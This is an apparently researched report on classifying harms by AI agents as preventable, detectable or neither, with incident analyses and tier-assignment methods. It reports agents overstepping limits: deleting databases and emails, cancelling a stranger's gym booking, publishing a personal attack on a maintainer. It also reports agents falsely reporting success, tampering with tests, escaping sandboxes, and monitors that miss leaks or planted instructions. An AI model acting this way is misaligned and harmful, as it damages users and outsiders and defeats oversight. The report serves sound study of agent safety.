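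The mark is meant to keep deployers from relying on an audit where it can't help. An audit can only prevent repeats of an irreparable harm, so deployers should plan for the first occurrence as if there were no audit. Suppose a harm costs $100,000 each time and would happen five times a year if nobody noticed it. An audit that stops it after the first time saves $400,000 in the first year. If the harm can happen only once, the audit saves nothing, and the deployer has to plan for the full $100,000.

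Changing a system's configuration can change whether a harm is marked as repairable, even if the agent stays the same. If a company's only backups are on the same volume as its data, it should mark the loss of that volume as irreparable. Once it has a tested copy elsewhere, it can mark the loss as repairable, except for data added since the last backup.

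## Harms that neither limits nor audits reach

A harm belongs in the third tier if no usable limit would stop it and no feasible audit would find it. A limit is *usable* if the agent can still do its legitimate task under it. An audit is *feasible* if someone with access to the records could do it with existing tools, and if it would cost less than both the harm it could avert and the value of the task.

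A harm belongs in the third tier only if both limits and audits fail to catch it. If a limit would have stopped the act, the harm is preventable, even if nobody could ever trace its consequences. Silent failures that somebody eventually found, like those in Wu's records, are detectable harms, even if detection took a long time. Documented third-tier cases are scarce because anyone who can write one up has already detected the harm, so this section has to rely heavily on hypothetical cases.

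### Three senses of "nothing works"

Someone who says that nothing would have caught a harm may mean that a control was *impossible in principle*, because the information it receives isn't enough to decide the case, even for a cleverer judge. This depends on what the control has access to. For example, nobody can tell the calls in Ray's matched pairs apart by their content alone, but a capable judge usually could if it also had the source of the instruction behind each call.

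They may instead mean that it was *impossible with present tools*, because nobody can yet process the available information reliably. For example, a long contract's wording may expose a client to a loss that every available checker misses. Better tools can make this judgment out of date within months.

People who say a harm could not be prevented or detected may also mean that the cost would have defeated the purpose of the task. A firm could have an employee redo everything its agent does. This would catch most errors, but the firm would then have no reason to keep the agent. Which harms fall into this group depends on prices. For example, Anthropic's wide search for past intrusions would have been prohibitively expensive if people rather than a model had read the flagged transcripts.

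### Missing facts and missing standards

Suppose an agent manages the calendar of a small engineering firm and declines a meeting with an old customer because the week is full. Nobody at the firm knew that the customer wanted to discuss a large order. The customer places the order elsewhere and never mentions it.

The agent had permission to decline meetings, and the week was full. A gate would have allowed the refusal, and an auditor with a complete log would find nothing wrong with it. A rule against ever declining a customer would have prevented the loss, but it would also have filled the diary, which the agent was meant to prevent. The firm could phone everyone the agent turned away and ask what they had wanted, which might work but could easily take more time than the agent saves.

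An auditor may also have all the facts but no clear standard for judging them. Suppose a research foundation uses an agent to cut 400 proposals to a shortlist of 40, and the agent drops an unusual idea that would have succeeded. Experts disagree about the proposal, and because the project wasn't funded, no result will show who was right. By contrast, the Lovable app could have been checked against a clear standard (a logged-out visitor must not get other people's records), but nobody had done so.

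With enough money and patience, the foundation could fund a random sample of the rejected proposals and compare them with the chosen ones ten years later. This would test the agent's selections as a whole, but it wouldn't show what would have become of a rejected proposal outside the sample.

Economists have studied purchases that leave the buyer in a similar position. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, recounts that Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification included *search goods*, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect beforehand, and *experience goods*, such as wine, whose quality they learn by consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is a standard example, because the car can run well even if the mechanic cheated the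 customer. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that the customer still worries after the repair and the bill, because the mechanic may have charged for work never done or replaced a sound part.

A coding agent can do the same to its user. If it rewrites a whole module when changing one line would have fixed the bug, the tests pass either way, and the user pays for the extra computing and has more unfamiliar code to maintain. The economic literature is mostly about sellers who profit from their customers' ignorance, but an agent can overdo a job without anyone intending it.

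Not every harm involving a credence good belongs in the third tier, because the term describes only what the buyer can judge. A second mechanic who examined the car before the repair could have said whether the part was sound, and an experienced programmer may recognise the needless rewrite. Software is also easier to check than a car, because a deployer can save the original code and have somebody else attempt the repair from there. Nobody can rerun the declined meeting this way, since the customer has already gone elsewhere.

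### Leaks that appear only when runs are compared

A gate judges one run of an agent at a time, and so do most audits. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, showed that this is not enough for some security policies. They model a system as the set T of all the runs it could produce. An ordinary property P is a set of acceptable runs, and the system complies if

T ⊆ P

so each run passes or fails by itself. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of acceptable systems, and the system complies if

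T ∈ H

Whether a run is acceptable can depend on what other runs are possible. For example, a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit can produce either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit reveals it, but someone who receives a single 1 can't tell which of the two programs produced it.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. In their example, a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free or busy, but its offers must not depend on why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where the same busy slot holds a confidential interview. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so neither offer is wrong by itself. But the reason for the busy slot has affected the offer, and someone who knows the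 pattern could learn about the interview.

Their rule compares any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the request and other nonsensitive information, and hi is the sensitive contents of the calendar. D picks out the part of hi that is allowed to influence the offer, in this case which slots are free. The assistant's message is obs, and α keeps the parts of it that matter, such as the slots offered. If everything allowed to influence the offer is the same in two runs, the offer must be the same too.

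A run is always consistent with itself, so every run complies on its own. A monitor that sees only single runs and never flags a compliant one therefore can't flag anything, however capable its model. Pandey and colleagues illustrated this with nine language models. When the models judged the steps of each run separately, eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked a step in 3 trials, compared with 1 in a harmless control. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17.

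*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reviews a decade of methods for specifying and monitoring rules that compare runs of ordinary programs. But none of the six agent guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

Whether the scheduling leak can be prevented or only detected depends on what information the assistant needs. If it needs only free and busy times, the calendar can withhold the reasons, which prevents the leak. If it needs the reasons, perhaps to work out which meetings it can move, the deployer can detect a leak by running the assistant on copies of the calendar that differ only in the reason. Pandey and colleagues ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 episodes, which rules out a rate above 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported one leak, but the slots offered were identical, and the software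 had counted a chance difference in wording.

Weak leaks remain among the harms that can be neither prevented nor detected. An agent's offers vary somewhat at random, so no finite number of runs can prove that they don't depend on the secret. An agent whose leak affects one calendar in 10,000 would pass any test that most deployers would pay for.

### Small losses over many decisions

Harm can also build up from acts that are each easy to defend. A gate can keep a running total if someone can set a limit in advance. Pandey and colleagues tested a calendar agent that, in 22 of 60 runs, disclosed more in total than its user had agreed to, although each disclosure was permissible by itself. It still did so in 20 runs when a guard checked the purpose of each action, but in none when a guard tracked the total. The guard that tracked the total also blocked nothing in the harmless control runs.

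For some losses, there is no limit that a gate could enforce by keeping a running count. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a cap on the mean response time over all of a system's runs. Whether one delay is acceptable then depends on all the others. A purchasing agent can cause this kind of loss.

Suppose a firm's agent compares several offers for each order and always picks the second best. The offers differ in price, delivery time and likely quality, and the top two are close, so a sensible buyer could have made any one of these choices. A gate could stop the agent only if it could identify the best offer, and a simpler rule, such as requiring the lowest price, would block many good purchases. Reviewing orders afterwards doesn't help much either, because the firm never learns how the goods it didn't buy would have turned out.

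The firm can still discover the loss by experiment. It sends each new order at random either to the agent or to an experienced buyer who picks the best offer, and then compares the average cost of the two groups, including delays and returns. Without random assignment, the buyer might get the harder orders. Let d be the agent's average extra cost per order and σ the standard deviation of costs between orders, after allowing for what was ordered. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

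15.7 · (σ/d)²

orders. Suppose the firm places 5,000 orders a year, σ is $200, and the buyer's time costs $30 per order.

| Extra cost per order | Loss per year | Orders in the trial | Duration | Cost of the buyer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $100,000 | about 3,100 | 7.5 months | $47,000 |
| $10 | $50,000 | about 12,500 | 2.5 years | $188,000 |
| $5 | $25,000 | about 50,000 | 10 years | $753,000 |

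If the agent wastes $20 per order, the trial costs less than half a year's losses, so the harm moves into the second tier. If the same behavior wastes $5 per order, the trial costs as much as thirty years of losses, and the harm stays in the third tier.

The firm could use a second agent instead of the buyer, which would remove most of the labour cost. The trial to detect a $5 loss would still take ten years, and it would show no difference if both agents had the same habit. Even a successful trial would give only an average, so the firm could replace the agent but couldn't identify any particular order as wrong.

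A trial is also less useful if the firm doesn't know which orders to examine. The agent might choose well on average but badly for one small group of orders. An auditor who checked 1,000 unrelated groupings at the 5% significance level would expect about 50 to look bad by chance.

### Outsiders who never learn the cause

An agent's deployer has the agent's logs. But other people don't always know when they are dealing with an agent, so they may be unable to hold anyone accountable for harm, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability. The brief also lists lost earnings from a missed job opportunity among the losses that are hard to establish in law.

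Suppose a neighbour asks a property manager's AI agent about local builders, and the agent mentions that one of them finished a job late. This is true and an ordinary thing to say, but the manager had caused the delay by changing the plans over the phone, and nobody wrote that down. The neighbour hires someone else. The builder could have corrected the story but never hears of the conversation, and the manager has no reason to reread it. Banning the agent from discussing builders would prevent this, and little would be lost if such questions are rare. But the ban would be unworkable for an agent whose job is to give references.

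If the manager had the relevant facts on file but never checked them, the harm would be detectable. A harm doesn't belong in the third tier just because nobody cared to look for it, although the result for the victim may be the same.

### The gym waitlist

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes an incident that harmed someone other than the agent's user. An Australian man, identified in the press only as Andrew, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book a popular gym class. The agent discovered that the gym's booking software let one customer cancel another's reservation. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist. The agent removed the person in first place and told Andrew it had done so.

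Andrew told the agent to undo the removal, but it couldn't put a stranger back because the software did check whose account was being used for bookings and waitlist sign-ups. The stranger could rejoin only at the end of the list, and apparently nobody contacted them. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* page dates the incident to April 30, 2026, more than three months before the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it.

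Accounts differ on whether Andrew prompted the agent to remove the stranger. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the removal after his request to move up the list, as does the account quoted by the security writer Schneier in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). According to The Next Web, the ABC reported that the agent had removed the stranger before Andrew asked. The order matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't change the harm's tier.

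The harm belongs in the first tier. An ownership check before cancellations, like the one the booking software ran for bookings, would have stopped the removal without affecting any legitimate customer. Andrew couldn't change that software, but he could have had the agent ask him before cancelling anything. Australia's cyber security authority, ASD (2026), recommends human review of agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

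No audit was needed to find the harm either, because the agent reported it at once. The agent could not restore the stranger's place, though the gym's staff presumably could have if asked. The stranger may never have learned why they lost it, but the tier depends on whether anyone, not just the victim, could have prevented or detected the harm.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human behind every contribution, and he had reserved this task for beginners. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's blog.

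Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that software was running unattended. The operator later came forward anonymously and said they had told the agent to blog often about its work, but had not asked for the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. These are the target's own estimates, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility.

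If the operator's account is true, the post was preventable. The operator wanted the blog so they could follow the agent's work without getting messages, which a private page would also have allowed. The system could also have held each public post until the operator approved it, while the agent kept coding. The agent's comments on other people's projects would have been harder to restrict, because discussing code was part of its task. If the operator ordered the attack, no limit under the operator's control would have helped, and prevention would have depended on the site that hosted the blog.

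Shambaugh noticed the post, recognised it as an agent's work and drafted a public reply the same day. He had unusual advantages, since he already knew how such agents worked and had hours to spend replying. Even so, by his account, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

Shambaugh can see comments on the attack, but he could not find out if an employer read it and quietly dropped his application, and no audit would detect that loss. It still belongs in the first tier, because holding back the post would have prevented everything that followed from it. Deployers therefore have a reason to limit what agents publish, even if they expect to notice a bad post quickly.

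### Loss of skill and independence

Wang and colleagues list dependency as a type of failure, and suggest that people who routinely hand over a task may become less competent at it. Their example is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and whose hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a fatal 37-minute trip. This is evidence of heavy reliance, but it doesn't show that the driver had lost any skill.

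Suppose a bookkeeper has an agent reconcile the accounts every month for three years. The agent does it well, and by the end the bookkeeper can no longer find the errors it might one day make. A limit on the agent's actions can't prevent this loss of skill without blocking work the firm wants done. The logs don't reveal it either, because they record only the agent's correct reconciliations. The bookkeeper would probably also be the one to audit the agent, so the lost skill makes other harms harder to detect.

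The firm could detect a loss of skill by having the bookkeeper do one month's accounts by hand every quarter and comparing the results with earlier ones, provided that somebody measured the bookkeeper's skill at the start. Independence of opinion is harder to test. Someone who lets an agent draft all their letters may gradually adopt its opinions along with its phrasing, and there is no record of what they would otherwise have come to think. An experiment with many people could reveal an average effect, but not whether a particular person had been affected.

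It is also unclear when such a change counts as harm. Few people regret having forgotten how to do long division. The bookkeeper's loss of skill matters because the firm relies on that skill as a safeguard, but for many other skills, there is no agreement on whether losing them is a harm.

### Whether the third tier is empty

A sceptic could object that this tier is empty, because a deployer can prevent any harm by forbidding the task and can find any hidden loss by measuring more.

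Forbidding the task stops the harm, but a harm counts as preventable only if the agent can still do its legitimate work. A deployer who takes the diary away from the agent avoids the risk but also loses the benefit of having the agent do that job.

The objection is stronger when the deployer forbids only part of the task. The engineering firm could let the agent accept meetings and leave refusals to a person. If refusals are rare, this limit is usable, and the lost order becomes preventable insofar as the person would have asked the customer what the meeting was about. But if half of all requests end in refusal, the agent saves little time. The deployer therefore has to describe the legitimate task before classifying its harms. Otherwise anyone could remove every harm from the third tier by redefining the task each time one turned up.

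More measurement moves some harms into the second tier, as the purchasing trial shows. But detecting a loss half as large per order takes four times as many orders, so any budget leaves some losses too small to find, and these can add up to a lot of money. If the firm put all 5,000 of a year's orders into the trial, it would have about a one-in-five chance of missing a loss just under $16 per order, which comes to $79,000 a year. With 20,000 orders a year, the loss it could miss at the same odds falls to about $8 per order, but the yearly total doubles to $158,000.

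Measurement also can't supply a missing standard or a fact that nobody recorded. Cheaper reviewers and better tools will make more audits feasible, so a deployer who puts a harm in the third tier because of cost or the limits of current tools should recheck that classification periodically. Those improvements would do little for the engineering firm, because its log doesn't contain the reason for the customer's request.

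## How to assign an incident to a tier

Anyone who wants to classify a reported incident has to answer five questions, in this order:

1. What exactly was the harm, and who suffered it? Each harm needs its own answer. In the Replit case, the deleted records and the invented test results are separate harms.
2. Which of the agent's actions caused it? The assessor lists every action without which the harm would not have happened. If the agent took none of them, the harm falls outside the classification.
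3. Could a hard limit known beforehand have stopped one of those actions and still let the agent do its task? If so, the harm belongs in the first tier.
4. If no such limit existed, would a feasible audit have found the harm? The assessor has to say who would have checked which record, and what would have shown them that something was wrong. If no audit fits that description, the harm belongs in the third tier.
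5. Could somebody still have repaired the damage after a realistic detection delay? The answer marks a second-tier harm as repairable or irreparable. It is useful for first-tier harms too, because the limit was evidently missing when the incident happened.

Blocking any one of the listed actions is enough to prevent a harm. The PocketOS agent deleted data using an access token it had found. According to Wang and colleagues, the token was meant for managing domain names, and nothing indicated that it could also delete data. Crane may not have known that it could, but he could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it.

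### Why the configuration and the date matter

The answers for a given harm depend on the configuration and the date. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. He had asked only for information, so a ban on purchases would have prevented the harm without affecting the task. Someone who uses the same agent for the weekly shopping can't ban purchases, so for them an unwanted dozen is a second-tier harm, which they can detect from the receipt.

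The assessor also needs a rule about what they may change, or they could redesign the deployment until the harm disappeared. They may add a limit on what the agent can do or reach, but the task, tools, logs, backups and the terms that outsiders accept stay as they were.

A harm counts as preventable if a limit could have stopped it, even if nobody had installed that limit. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the Kiro outage, but the outage was preventable before that change too. Whether a harm can be repaired depends more directly on when it happened. Railway now gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion requested by software, so a loss like PocketOS's would be much easier to reverse today.

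### Eight cases

The table covers the main harm from each of seven incidents. In the eighth case, which is hypothetical, an agent pays a supplier, the money leaves at once, and the required confirmation never arrives.

| Case | Harm | Limit that would have stopped it | Could someone repair it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Business records deleted | Hold delete commands until the user approves | Yes, by rollback | First |
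| Kiro | Cloud service interrupted | Require a second person to approve deleting a live environment | The service, but not the lost hours | First |
| PocketOS | Live database deleted | Keep the token out of the agent's reach | The data, but not the lost Saturday | First |
| OpenClaw inbox | Emails deleted | Hold deletions until the user approves | Probably, from the trash | First |
| Lovable | User records exposed | Block publication until the app refuses logged-out requests | No | First |
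| Waitlist | Stranger's place lost | Ask the user before any cancellation | Presumably, by the gym's staff | First |
| Maintainer | Personal attack published | Hold public posts until the operator approves | Only in part | First |
| Missing confirmation | Money paid without confirmation | None, if the money has to leave first | If the payee returns it | Second |

The seven first-tier ratings are weak evidence of how common preventable harm is, because well-known incidents tend to be dramatic single acts, such as deletions, which are the easiest kind to block.

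Two of the cases change tier when the configuration changes. If the owner pays through an escrow service that releases the money only when the payee confirms, a missing confirmation no longer costs the owner the money, so the loss moves to the first tier.

Planning ahead helps when the agent itself must take the missing step, such as sending the supplier a payment notice. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan before it calls any tool, and a verifier checks that every path through the plan meets the rules, including rules about required later steps. A separate monitor blocks calls that break the rules during the run. In tests on 207 tasks, agents using the system broke no rules, while the best alternative complied in at most 93% of cases. But an agent can still stop halfway through a sound plan, so failing to send the payment notice remains a second-tier harm.

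The inbox case can fall into any of the three tiers. Yue wanted only suggestions, so her agent didn't need to delete anything, and the harm is first-tier. Suppose another owner wants the agent to clear the inbox unaided. Requiring approval for each deletion would return the work to the owner, and no gate can reliably predict which old emails will matter later. A wrong deletion is then a second-tier harm, because the owner can find and reverse it by checking the trash in time. If the mail service has no trash and no deletion log, the same mistake is a third-tier harm, because the owner may never learn that the email existed.

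### Hindsight

Almost any harm looks preventable once an assessor knows how the incident ended, because anyone can then write a rule against the exact act that caused it. To call a harm preventable, the assessor therefore needs evidence that somebody could have thought of the rule beforehand.

The best evidence for an incident's tier dates from before the harm. Lemkin had typed an instruction to freeze the code, and Yue had told her agent to wait for her approval, so both had identified the danger and lacked only a way to enforce their instructions. Amazon normally required a second person's approval for changes like Kiro's. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had reported losing a volume through a software request.

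Without such evidence, the assessor can ask whether a general rule, written without this incident in mind, would have covered the act. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes five rules of this kind. Each requires approval or confirmation before one class of risky action: destroying something, removing a protection, committing money, sending data outside, or changing a device or its settings. The rule for destructive actions is

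□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

Here □ means "at every moment" and ⧫ means "at some earlier point", so every destructive action a must already have approval. The paper counts cancellations as destructive, so this rule covers the waitlist case. The attack on Shambaugh arguably falls under the rule about sending data outside. But these rules appeared after all seven incidents, so they may themselves reflect hindsight.

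The Lovable leak fits none of the five, because the harmful act was writing a faulty function. Its first-tier rating depends on the logged-out test, which somebody could have run before publication. An assessor who doubts that anyone would have thought of that test could reasonably put it in the second tier and mark it irreparable.

Hindsight also makes it easy to underestimate how much a limit would have disrupted ordinary work. An incident report describes one harmful action and none of the thousands of harmless ones that the same limit would have delayed. Requiring approval for every deletion seems a minor inconvenience compared with losing a database, but a coding agent may delete temporary files all day. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* suggests making its rules more precise by tying each approval to a particular object and period. Before calling a harm preventable,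 the assessor should estimate how often the limit would interrupt work in an ordinary week.

### Reports that omit the configuration

Incident reports often leave out the facts these questions depend on. Neither of the two public repositories that Wang and colleagues used records whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or how many actions separated the last human input from the harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues, who rebuilt incidents for ROGUE-AI, found that reports seldom include the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. In 11 of the 51 rebuilds in which current models initially caused no harm, the report had omitted a necessary detail of the product.

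An assessor can leave the tier open when a deciding fact is missing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in its catalogue of 487 agent-related events, recording missing facts as missing instead of filling them in with guesses. Its statistics leave out how safeguards performed because too few sources described this.

For example, the agent that exported 45,000 customer records from a financial firm had the job of reconciliation, which means checking that sets of accounts agree. If that job never required sending customer records outside the firm, the firm could have banned such exports without disrupting the agent's work, and the harm belongs in the first tier. If the agent routinely sent records to new recipients, a gate would have had to distinguish a deceptive request from an honest one, and the harm may belong in the second. It is unclear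 from Wang and colleagues' account which was true.

### Wrong attribution

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had deleted a finished reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's claim that the project could not be restored and that hundreds of days of work were lost. An assessor who trusted these reports would probably have put the deletion in the first tier, because an agent rarely needs permission to delete a finished series.

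The broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion of one of its reality series and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived, but the show had to be recut for a launch in 2027. The incident doesn't belong in any tier because no agent caused the deletion.

A company's denial also needs scrutiny. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the engineer's permissions, whereas TV4 had no obvious reason to protect an AI agent.

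Errors as large as the one about the television series seem rare, but smaller ones are common. When Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources available, 168 were correct and 76 needed correction. Another 2 conflicted with their sources, including the record of the television deletion, and 7 remained unconfirmed. Most corrections were to a number, a date or a model's name, which seldom affect the tier. An error about whether data was recoverable matters more, because it can change a harm's mark from repairable to irreparable.

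It can also be unclear whether an agent acted at all. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 of their 487 records as debatable on this point. Among events in which an agent acted, the share with realised harm was 33% as originally coded, but it ranged from 27% to 42% depending on how they counted the debatable records. None of these figures includes agents' mistakes that a company blamed on an employee, because nobody reports those as agent incidents.

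### What medicine learned about rating preventability

Hospital reviewers have faced the same problem for decades. They read a patient's record and decide whether medical care caused an injury, called an *adverse event*, and then whether better care could have avoided it. The second judgement is much less consistent. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the same records of deceased patients twice. Agreement was good on whether an adverse event had occurred but only fair on whether it was preventable. The committee also found more adverse events on the second reading.

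Published estimates of the share of hospital deaths that are preventable also vary widely. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites figures from 6% to 27%. Real differences between hospitals may explain some of that spread, but inconsistent judgement could explain much of it. When the British government planned to rank hospitals by having reviewers assess 2,000 deaths a year, *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) argued that the method was unsuitable, partly because it is hard to tell whether any individual death was avoidable.

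Researchers can test whether a limit would have prevented an agent incident by rebuilding the incident, adding the limit and checking whether it stops the harm and still lets the agent finish the task. Doctors can't do this with a hospital death, because they can't treat the patient again. The test is only as reliable as the reconstruction. ROGUE-AI never reproduced the harm in its cloud-operations version of the Kiro deletion, and it attributes most failures to reproduce a harm to missing context.

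There is less evidence on whether people would agree about an agent incident's tier. Wang, Alam and colleagues had a language model relabel 72 real-world incidents without showing it the existing labels. It matched them on whether an attacker was involved in 66 cases (92%) and on the root cause in 55 (76%). Such percentages can mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

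κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.68 for attackers and 0.70 for root causes. These values are close because few incidents involved an attacker, so chance alone would produce agreement about attackers in about three quarters of all incidents.

Tier ratings could look misleadingly consistent if most harms fall in one tier, because coders would often agree by chance. If two coders each put seven in eight harms in the first tier at random, they would agree 78% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.54.

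Even the ROGUE-AI figures may overstate how reliably incidents can be assigned to tiers. The model that relabelled the incidents had earlier settled disputes over the original labels, so the check was not fully independent. Judging preventability is also different from identifying a root cause, and the hospital results suggest it is harder. Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistics for their registry, because the second person who checked every record could see the first person's labels.

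Coding agent incidents reliably would therefore take at least two people who work separately and write down the limit or audit they have in mind. If one coder puts the attack on Shambaugh in the first tier and another in the second, their notes may show that they disagree only about whether an operator could realistically approve every post. They can then check how often the agent posted. It would also help if coders scored their confidence, much as doctors in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) rated preventability from 0 to 100 as well as on a five-point scale. If the coders still disagree, they can calculate any totals both ways, as Kumar and colleagues did with their debatable records.

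## What share of recorded harms falls in each tier

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to sort recorded harms by AI agents into preventable, only detectable, and neither. A few studies come close, and three collections of incidents contain counts that allow rough bounds. In the collection that best suits the question, 61% of the harmful incidents had a cause that limiting an agent's access or authority would address, and looser readings raise that to 71% or 85%. No collection can give a figure for the third tier, because harms that nobody finds are never recorded. The shares, bounds and estimates below are original calculations from published counts.

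### The closest existing studies

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) come closest to a count by tier. They collected 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged whether software controls around the model could have stopped each one. They rated 40 (77%) as fully preventable and 11 as partly mitigable. They attributed only one incident mainly to the model's own goals. It involved CICERO, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

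That 77% is probably too high for the first tier. The controls considered include output filters and monitors that have to judge what a model is doing, and these miss some harm. The paper counts failures that a control could have blocked or contained, without assessing whether the agent could still have done its job. Some of the cases involve chatbots that didn't use tools to act. The paper also argues for these same controls, and it has no category for harm that only an audit can find.

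A second count in the same paper shows how the choice of cases can determine the result. Ng and colleagues reviewed 32 cases in which a model or agent wrongly reported success, and for each they named the evidence that would have exposed the claim. That evidence was a citation lookup in 8 cases, a captured log in 8 and a test run in 7. In the other 9 it was a person's approval, a check of an outside system or a screenshot. The count can't show that every false report is detectable, because 31 of the 32 were core cases, and a case qualified as core only if known facts contradicted the claim. False reports that nobody could check were therefore excluded from the sample.

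The largest study, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), addresses a different question, which is what could have stopped the system. Two language models from rival companies coded cases from the AI Incident Database, and Perez settled their disagreements. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of these, somebody had a means of stopping it and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or the legal authority for it was missing. Perez rated no incident as impossible to stop in principle.

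Some harms may still belong in the third tier. The study counts a stop even if it comes after much of the harm, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts. It also counts a stop that leaves the system unable to work. The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and only 120 incidents involved systems that acted with little supervision, including self-driving cars and robots.

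Perez's figures imply that nobody stopped 82 of those 120, and that somebody had a way to stop 47 of the 82 (57%). The equivalent share for all systems is 35%. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the study's autonomy labels are its least reliable, but it fits cases like Kiro, where Amazon had a sign-off rule and did not apply it.

The 2026 paper *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* sorts threats to agents in regulated finance into almost the same three categories as the tiers: those that a design prevents, those that an audit is sure to detect, and those that are only reduced. Planted instructions can fall into either of the last two. An audit that compares decisions with the written policy will flag a planted instruction that pushes a decision away from what the policy implies, but it will find no mismatch if the resulting decision is one the policy also allows. The paper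 doesn't count how often each threat has done harm.

Even in well-known incidents, what can be detected may depend on which tool the agent used. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) assesses what a proposed system of tamper-proof records could have shown in nine real incidents. For Summer Yue's inbox, the records could have identified every unapproved deletion if the agent had used a dedicated email tool. If it had used a general command line, they could have shown only that it ran an unapproved command, not which emails it deleted.

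*Agent Mesh* (2026) has good data on 147 incidents in a single system whose agents delegate work to one another, but it does not break them down by category. The researchers had diagnosed the incidents themselves, and they argue that if they now assigned categories too, the distribution "would measure our labelling more than the system". The same caution applies to every share below.

### Causes of harm in ROGUE-AI's catalogue

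Wang, Alam and colleagues built a catalogue from which to choose incidents to rebuild. Their software searched the web in six rounds for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. It found 253, of which 199 qualified. To qualify, an incident had to involve harm caused by an action the agent chose. In 72 of the 199, a real party suffered harm. The rest were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, incidents in vendors' own tests, and attack campaigns from threat reports.

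The catalogue suits the question best because it separates realised harm from demonstrated weaknesses and assigns each incident a root cause. Of the 72 incidents with realised harm, 62 involved no attacker and 32 involved data loss, the most common harm. The last column of this table is a running total of the causes, starting from the top row.

| Root cause | Incidents | Limit that might fit | Running share of 72 |
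|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | Keep live systems and unlisted recipients out of reach | 32% |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | Require approval or set a cap | 61% |
| Disregarded instruction | 7 | Turn the instruction into a gate | 71% |
| Goal overreach | 10 | Restrict tools and network access to the task | 85% |
| Other causes | 11 | Depends on the case | 100% |

*Wrong target* means the agent used the wrong database, path, recipient, account, amount or unit. For example, Claude Code ran a command that removed the live servers of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. *Unchecked authority* means the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or held for confirmation. Together, these causes account for 44 of the 72 incidents (61%), and the obvious remedy for both is to restrict the agent's access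 or authority.

The looser readings add incidents in which the remedy is less certain. A gate could have enforced many of the instructions that agents disregarded, and counting these cases raises the total to 51 incidents (71%). Adding *goal overreach*, which covers agents that left their assigned scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox, brings it to 61 (85%), but this assumes that somebody could have defined the scope precisely enough for software to enforce it. The second tier therefore accounts for at most 39% of recorded incidents on the strictest reading and 15% on the loosest.

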